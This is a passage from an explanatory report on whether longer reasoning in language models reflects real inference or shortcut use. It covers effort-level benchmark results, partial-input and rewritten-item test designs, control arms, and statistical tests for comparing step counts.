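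That comparison favours lower effort because it sets finished reasoning against interrupted reasoning. Carlon and colleagues therefore also compared runs at a fixed length of 512 tokens. Most of the lower settings' lead came from questions on which their runs had finished and the high-effort runs had not. Where both were still reasoning, the difference was small and inconsistent. High effort could also be more accurate once its runs were allowed to finish. The lower settings led mainly because their runs stopped earlier, with little sign that they reasoned better per token.

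When Carlon and colleagues asked Qwen3-14B to be concise and to prioritise an early usable answer, its accuracy on MMLU-Pro at 512 tokens rose from 59.7 to 63.5 percent. Accuracy was 2.7 points higher even on questions where neither run had finished, so the instruction had changed the reasoning as well as its length. The gain at 2,048 tokens was too small to be clear.

### Recent models on recent benchmarks

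Three benchmarks from October and November 2026 compare effort levels on problems that are probably too recent to be in the models' training data. *CaveBench* (2026) asks six-step questions about images of physical apparatus, *Bench the Weights* (2026) asks AI agents to repair faulty neural networks, and *Argo-Bench* (2026) gives agents data-analysis tasks of the kind that large companies have. These are some of the scores in percent, with a dash where there is no separate figure:

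| Benchmark | Model | Low | Medium | High | Extra high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *CaveBench* | Sol | 59.5 | – | 74.0 | – |
| *CaveBench* | Gemini | 15.5 | – | 8.0 | – |
| *Bench the Weights* | GPT-6.2 Sol | 49 | 35 | – | 50 |
| *Bench the Weights* | GPT-6.1 Terra | 26 | 32 | 35 | 30 |
| *Bench the Weights* | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 12 | 12 | 20 | 24 |
| *Argo-Bench* | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 18.3 | 26.9 | 26.2 | – |
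| *Argo-Bench* | Qwen 3.8 Max | 21.1 | 26.3 | 24.4 | – |

The clearest gains are on *Argo-Bench*, where the GPT-6 and Claude models improved with every increase in reasoning effort. Going from high to extra high still added 1.9 to 11.5 points. Qwen's score declined slightly, possibly because it has the shortest context window of the models tested and was the only one to run out of space.

Much of the variation in scores on *Bench the Weights* could be noise. One model scored 18 and 28 percent in two runs at medium effort, a larger gap than between any two of its effort levels. Claude Sonnet 5.5 probably improved mostly because it worked longer. It stopped after 7 to 10 minutes at the lower effort settings and after 15 to 18 minutes at the higher ones.

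The differences on *CaveBench* are harder to attribute to chance. By Miller's formula, with 200 questions per setting, Sol's gain is 3.1 standard errors and Gemini's loss is 2.3. More effort therefore helped Sol and probably hurt Gemini on the same new questions. *CaveBench* suggests that extra reasoning can make a model attend to more details of an image without making it interpret them correctly.

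Gains and losses partly cancel across effort levels too. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* reports that a model called Inkling solved 16 more questions at medium effort than at low. It solved 21 that it had missed at low effort, but failed all four attempts on five that it had solved. Some losses like these are bound to happen by chance. If a model has a 25 percent chance of success per attempt at both settings, and one success in four attempts counts as solving the question, it will solve the question at low effort and fail it at medium 22 percent of the time.

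### Unpublished physics problems and ARC-AGI-3

Unpublished problems are the best protection against recall. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 research calculations from theoretical physicists, each of which would typically take a leading expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 with web search and 46 without. The answers are numbers that are hard to guess, and none was public as far as Chandra and colleagues knew. Some of the physicists used AI tools while preparing their solutions, so answers could have leaked, but a leak is unlikely to explain such a high score.

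Many of the problems are altered versions of published calculations, which makes them a good test of inference. One is set in a four-dimensional spacetime, while the original paper works in five dimensions. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 found the paper's formulas, used them unchanged and got the wrong answer. GPT-6 Astra adapted them correctly. Its high score without web search suggests that it had memorised much of the literature, but memorised formulas alone would not have produced the new answers.

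The experiment doesn't show how much of this success came from longer reasoning, because Chandra and colleagues ran every model at its highest effort setting. Comparing the models with one another does not help much either:

| Model | Solved with web search | Output tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 of 50 | 18,000 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 of 50 | 143,000 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 of 50 | 115,000 |
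| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 of 50 | 460,000 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 of 50 | 194,000 |

The best model used by far the fewest tokens. A better model may need fewer tokens for the same calculation, so this does not show that GPT-6 Astra would have done as well at a lower setting.

ARC-AGI-3, the interactive successor to the grid puzzles on which researchers tested HRM and TRM, raises a similar difficulty. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) quotes ARC Prize results in which GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent with a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3 percent with the standard one. Leading models had scored under 1 percent in March 2026. Recall of the test items is a poor explanation for such a rise, but the setup alone changed the score by almost 30 points, so a comparison of effort levels would have to keep the setup fixed.

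## How to design a test that separates the explanations

The benefit of steps, which is accuracy after T steps minus accuracy after one, measures what longer reasoning contributed. It can't be calculated from a score at a single effort setting, like GPT-6 Astra's on the unpublished physics problems. Measuring this benefit on several versions of the same items helps identify its cause.

Take an invented dataset of 1,000 yes-or-no questions about short passages. One passage states that a parcel is in Ann's car and that the car is in Leeds. The question is whether the parcel is still in York. The answer is no, and working it out takes both facts. But the dataset has a flaw, because most questions with the word "still" have the answer no. The researcher prepares three versions of each item:

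- The intact version has the original passage and question.
- The partial version has only the question.
- The rewritten version has a slightly different passage, so that "still" no longer predicts the answer. If the car is in York, for example, the answer becomes yes.

Here are two invented sets of results, in percent. Guessing would score 50.

| Version | Shortcut case: one step / T steps | Gain | Inference case: one step / T steps | Gain |
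|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 70 / 80 | 10 | 70 / 80 | 10 |
| Partial | 60 / 69 | 9 | 60 / 60 | 0 |
| Rewritten | 50 / 51 | 1 | 50 / 65 | 15 |

An ordinary benchmark would report only the first row, where the two cases are identical. In the shortcut case, the steps help almost as much without the passage, but they barely help after the rewriting, when "still" no longer predicts the answer. In the inference case, the steps help only with the passage, and they continue to help after the rewriting.

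The difference of differences is the gain on intact items minus the gain on rewritten ones. It is 10 − 1 = 9 points in the shortcut case and 10 − 15 = −5 points in the inference case. One-step accuracy falls from 70 on intact items to 50 on rewritten ones in both cases, so it would not separate them. Subtracting the gains also cancels anything that lowers accuracy by the same amount at both step counts.

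The difference is −5 because the one-step model makes more errors without the shortcut, which leaves more for the steps to correct. The steps remove 10 of every 30 errors on intact items and 15 of every 50 on rewritten ones, or about a third in both, so they don't work better on rewritten items. In the shortcut case, they remove a third of the errors on intact items but only one in 50 on rewritten ones.

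### Taking away part of the input

*Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) lists the steps for building a partial-input baseline: choose which part of the input to keep, cut every training and test item down to that part, train a new model from scratch, and test it. Without retraining, a low score might mean only that the model had not been trained on questions without passages. To measure how much extra steps help on partial input, the researcher trains two such models, one with a single step and one with T steps.

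A gain on partial input shows that the extra steps can exploit a cue, but the model may not do so when given the full input. Editing only the cue tests this more directly. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) does this by moving one cue in an item and leaving the rest unchanged, so any change in the answer comes from the cue. In the parcel example, deleting "still" does not change the correct answer. If the deletion changes many of the model's answers after T steps but few after one, the extra steps have made the model more dependent on the word.

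Finding no gain on partial input doesn't rule out a shortcut. Feng and colleagues built a version of SNLI with one code word in each premise and another in each hypothesis. Only the pair of code words reveals the label, so a model that receives just one sentence can't use them, but a model that receives both can score 100 percent without understanding either sentence. Using such a shortcut might even take two steps. They also found a milder example in the real dataset, where adding just the last noun of the premise raised a hypothesis-only model's accuracy from 70.1 to 74.6 percent, although a person would learn almost nothing useful from a noun such as "camera".

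Researchers usually can't retrain commercial language models, so they have to remove part of the input at test time. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, did this with 12 models and three multiple-choice benchmarks. Each model answered with and without written reasoning, and with and without the question. Reasoning significantly improved accuracy in 25 of the 36 model-benchmark pairs when models received the full input, and in 15 when they received only the answer options. Raising GPT-5 Mini's reasoning effort from low to high improved its score without the question only slightly.

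Those 15 gains are not necessarily evidence of shortcuts, although a simple reading of the design would count them as such. The models' written reasoning often included an attempt to reconstruct the missing question. On ARC, a set of school science questions, the reconstructed question matched the real one in 83 percent of such cases when the answer was right and 9 percent when it was wrong. Balepur and colleagues could not rule out that the models had memorized some questions. But working out a question from its possible answers takes knowledge and some inference, so when a capable model shows a partial-input gain, the test should also examine how the model reached its answers.

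### Rewriting the items

Contrast sets, the small hand-written edits that Gardner and colleagues used, are a good basis for the rewritten version. The edits keep an item's misleading features but usually change its answer. Gardner and colleagues found that, for many datasets, one person could produce roughly 1,000 edited items in about a week of work.

The researcher should adjust this method by reversing only enough answers to make yes and no equally common among the questions with "still". If every edit reversed the answer, a cue that was right 60 percent of the time would become right 40 percent of the time. It would still carry information, because it would tend to predict the opposite answer, and a model that followed it would score below chance. The other items should get an edit of similar size that preserves the answer, such as changing Leeds to Hull.

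Gardner and colleagues also advise against choosing edits by whether a model fails on them, because the set would then reflect that model's quirks. In a test of whether more steps help, choosing edits this way would create a false gain. Suppose a one-step model guesses on a group of two-choice items and the researcher keeps only those it gets wrong. The one-step model scores zero on them, and a T-step model that also guesses will score about 50 percent.

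A rewritten item can be harder for reasons unrelated to the shortcut. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 grade-school maths problems into templates and generated 50 new versions of each with different names and numbers. Most of the 25 models tested did worse on the new versions, which the paper interpreted as a sign of limited reasoning. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) retested 20 of the models and found a statistically significant change in only eight. The new problems also tended to contain larger numbers, and after adjusting for this, the change remained significant in only four models.

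ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* analyzes one of the templates. The original problem has 62 toys, but the template draws the total from a range of 100 to 500. For the small model Phi-3.5-mini, the estimated chance of getting all three calculations right was 86.6 percent with numbers close to the original and 82.1 percent with the template's numbers. That 4.5-point difference is most of the 5.9 points the model lost on the whole benchmark, although one template may not be typical.

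Extra difficulty in the rewritten items can distort the difference of differences in either direction. Harder items may need more steps, which would increase the gain on those items and make the result look like inference. They may also be too hard at any step count, which would remove the gain and make the result look like a shortcut. Items that were too hard could have produced the 50 and 51 percent in the shortcut case.

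A fourth version of each item helps separate difficulty from the shortcut. It has the same kind of edit as the rewritten version, but the cue still predicts the answer. If the gain is 10 points on the intact items, 9 on the fourth version and 1 on the rewritten version, editing alone explains very little of the drop.

Wrong answers can also help separate the explanations. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) presents two edited versions of 279 competition maths problems. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 94.3 percent on the originals, 95.0 percent when the original method still worked, and 78.5 percent when a small edit required a different and harder method. The drop therefore combines the effect of added difficulty with that of habitually using the original method. One edited problem asks for the chance that three people at a round table, presenting in a set order, each sit next to the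 previous presenter. The correct answer is 1/36, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes gave 1/12, the answer to the original problem, where order did not matter. Huang and colleagues read 20 of o1-mini's errors and attributed about 40 percent to this kind of memorisation. In the parcel experiment, the researcher can likewise count how many wrong answers follow the cue.

Some rewritten items have no clear answer. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* reports that on problems with added distractors, recent models erred mainly where the distractor made the question ambiguous. A second person should therefore answer every rewritten item without knowing the intended answer, as Srikanth and Rudinger arranged for their edited sentence pairs.

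### Making the problems larger

Researchers often lengthen a problem so that answers memorised at the original size no longer work. Success on the longer version is good evidence that the model has learned a general procedure, but failure doesn't prove that it hasn't. Even with the right method, a model that performs each operation correctly 99 percent of the time will solve about 90 percent of problems that take ten operations and about 37 percent of problems that take 100.

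Failures are easier to interpret when the test problems' sizes fall between those used in training. Moosa and colleagues found that accuracy on textbook algorithms fell sharply at such sizes. Accumulating errors can't explain the drop, because the same models succeeded on larger problems when they had trained on that size.

Rewritten items can't rule out a shortcut that nobody has noticed. For example, if the answer to most questions about cars is "no", rewriting the "still" questions may leave that pattern in place. A large gain on rewritten items is therefore evidence against the known shortcut, but less direct evidence for better inference. Items from a different source offer some protection because their writers probably have different habits.

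### Adding the control arms

The design so far compares T steps with one, so it can't distinguish inference from averaging, training or extra computation. It also can't show whether choosing the number of steps helps. For that, the experiment needs more arms, each run on all versions of the items:

- A fixed-step arm takes the same number of steps on every input, equal to the adaptive model's average.
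- A compute-matched arm does as much computation in another form, such as a deeper network or a vote among several one-step models.
- A stopped arm is the multi-step model made to answer after one step.

The table shows what each explanation predicts if it accounts for the whole gain. The last three columns compare each arm with the adaptive model.

| Source of the gain | Gain on partial input | Gain on rewritten items | Fixed-step arm | Compute-matched arm | Stopped arm |
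|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference over several steps | small | large | about equal | worse | worse |
| Giving hard items more steps | small | large | worse | worse | worse |
| A shortcut that takes several steps | large | small | about equal | varies | worse |
| Averaging the steps' outputs | some | some | equal only if it also averages | equal if it is a vote | worse |
| Training over several steps | some | some | about equal | worse | about equal |
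| More computation of any kind | some | some | about equal | about equal | worse |

Real results will usually combine the patterns from several rows. The predictions for averaging, training and computation are less definite in the second and third columns, because all three can help a model use a shortcut as well as a sound method.

The fixed-step arm should differ from the adaptive model only in its step counts, with the same training and the same way of combining outputs, or the comparison can mislead. A deeper network used as the compute-matched arm also performs operations in sequence, so if it does as well as a looped one on rewritten items, both may be reasoning. A vote among one-step models better tests whether the sequence matters.

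A badly trained control makes any adaptive model look good, which may have happened in some of the ARC-AGI-1 comparisons. Researchers should therefore put equal effort into choosing the training settings for every model they compare.

### When to retrain and when to stop one model early

Stopping one trained model early is enough when the claim is about that model, for example that a company could run it with fewer steps without losing performance. It is also reasonable when the model was trained to answer after any number of steps. To test whether multi-step models are better than one-step models, researchers need to train a separate model for each step count.

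The stopped arm connects the two approaches by separating the effect of training from the effect of extra steps at test time. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model trained with one step scores 70 percent, and a model trained with T steps scores 77 percent when stopped after one and 80 percent when allowed to finish. Training then accounts for seven of the ten points and the extra steps at test time for three. ARC Prize's results for HRM had roughly this pattern. A model's own curve can also overstate the benefit of extra steps, as Huginn's did. If the stopped model scored 55 percent instead, its curve would suggest a 25-point benefit, although the full run beats the model trained with one step by only ten points.

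The reverse check is to train models with different limits and test them all under the same limit, as Xue and colleagues did with token limits. Any difference must then come from training. With a commercial model, the researcher can change only the effort setting, so the conclusion applies only to that product, not to multi-step training in general.

### Testing the items that change

Both step counts should face the same items, because most answers will not change and the comparison can then concentrate on those that do. Suppose the 1,000 intact items give these results:

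| | Right after T steps | Wrong after T steps |
|---|---|---|
| Right after one step | 640 | 60 |
| Wrong after one step | 160 | 140 |

One step gets 700 right and T steps get 800. McNemar's test uses only the 160 items that the extra steps fix and the 60 that they spoil. If the steps made no difference, an item that changed would be equally likely to go either way. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) gives the usual formula, where b and c are the two counts:

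χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

Here it gives 99² / 220 = 44.6, far above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5 percent level.

In the shortcut case, accuracy on the rewritten items rises from 50 to 51 percent. If the steps fix 105 items and spoil 95, the formula gives 9² / 200 = 0.4, which is no evidence of a benefit. If they fix ten and spoil none, the same one-point gain is hard to attribute to chance. An exact version of the test is better when so few items change. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), a paper on a Yiddish language model, uses this version, which treats each changed item as a fair coin toss. The chance of ten tosses all landing the same way is 2 × 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.2 percent.

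The difference between the gains on intact and rewritten items needs its own test, because a significant gain on one and an insignificant gain on the other do not prove that the gains differ. The researcher scores each version of an item +1 if the extra steps correct a wrong answer, −1 if they make a correct answer wrong, and 0 otherwise. Subtracting the rewritten version's score from the intact version's and averaging over all items gives the difference of differences.

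In the shortcut case, the scores have a variance of 0.21 on intact items and 0.20 on rewritten ones. If the two are uncorrelated, Miller's paired formula gives a standard error of √(0.41 / 1,000), or 2.0 points. The 9-point difference is therefore 4.4 standard errors from zero, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 5 to 13 points.

Detecting a small difference between gains takes a large test. In Miller's example, about 969 questions are enough to detect a 3-point difference between two models 80 percent of the time. With the variance above, the same formula gives about 3,600 items for a 3-point difference between two gains.

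Rewritten versions of the same item don't count as independent evidence, so Długosz and colleagues randomly resampled whole templates, each with all its versions, and recalculated the result 2,000 times. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library for paired comparisons that accounts for such groups of versions.

### Repeated answers and training runs

A language model can answer the same question differently each time. Running it twice at the same step count shows how many answers to expect to change even when the number of steps doesn't. In a retest in *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026), Claude Opus 5 rejected nine of 18 flawed items the first time and eight the second, but it gave the same verdict on only 11. A researcher who had changed the step count between the runs might have credited that change with fixing some items and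 spoiling others. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses this kind of test, comparing two samples from one model.

Averaging several answers to each question reduces this noise. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* reports that on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models have to differ by about 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant. Pairing and averaging together lower that threshold to 2 to 4 points. The averaged scores are fractions, so the researcher should use the paired formula instead of McNemar's test.

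Collecting more answers from one trained model doesn't show how much the results would vary if it were trained again. A claim about a training method needs several runs with different random seeds, which set the starting weights and the order of the data. Suppose five pairs of one-step and T-step models have gains of 9, 12, 4, 11 and 14 points. The average gain is 10, with a 95 percent interval of about 5 to 15 based on the variation between pairs. Testing a single pair on the 1,000 intact items gave an interval of about 7 to 13, which is too narrow because it leaves out the variation in training. Treating the five pairs' results as 5,000 independent items would make the interval narrower still. Xue and colleagues used eight seeds for their looped models and three for their much more expensive language-model training.

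### Choosing the step counts in advance

The researcher should fix the number of steps, T, before running anything on the test set. Suppose ten step counts are equally good and each score has an independent random error of one point. The highest of the ten scores will be about 1.5 points too high on average. The real bias is usually smaller, because the step counts are tested on the same items and their errors are correlated, but a gain of one or two points could still come entirely from choosing the step count with the best test score.

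Choosing T on a separate development set avoids the problem, as long as that set also contains rewritten items. A researcher testing Xue and colleagues' looped models would have chosen far too few loops if the development set had contained only familiar problems.

The comparisons also need to be chosen in advance, since five arms and four versions of each item give many chances of a false positive. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* separates comparisons written down before the main runs from those added later. It also adjusts for the number of tests with Holm's method, which compares the smallest of m p-values with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on until one exceeds its threshold. For the parcel experiment, the main comparison would be the difference of differences at one chosen T, and the other arms would help explain it.
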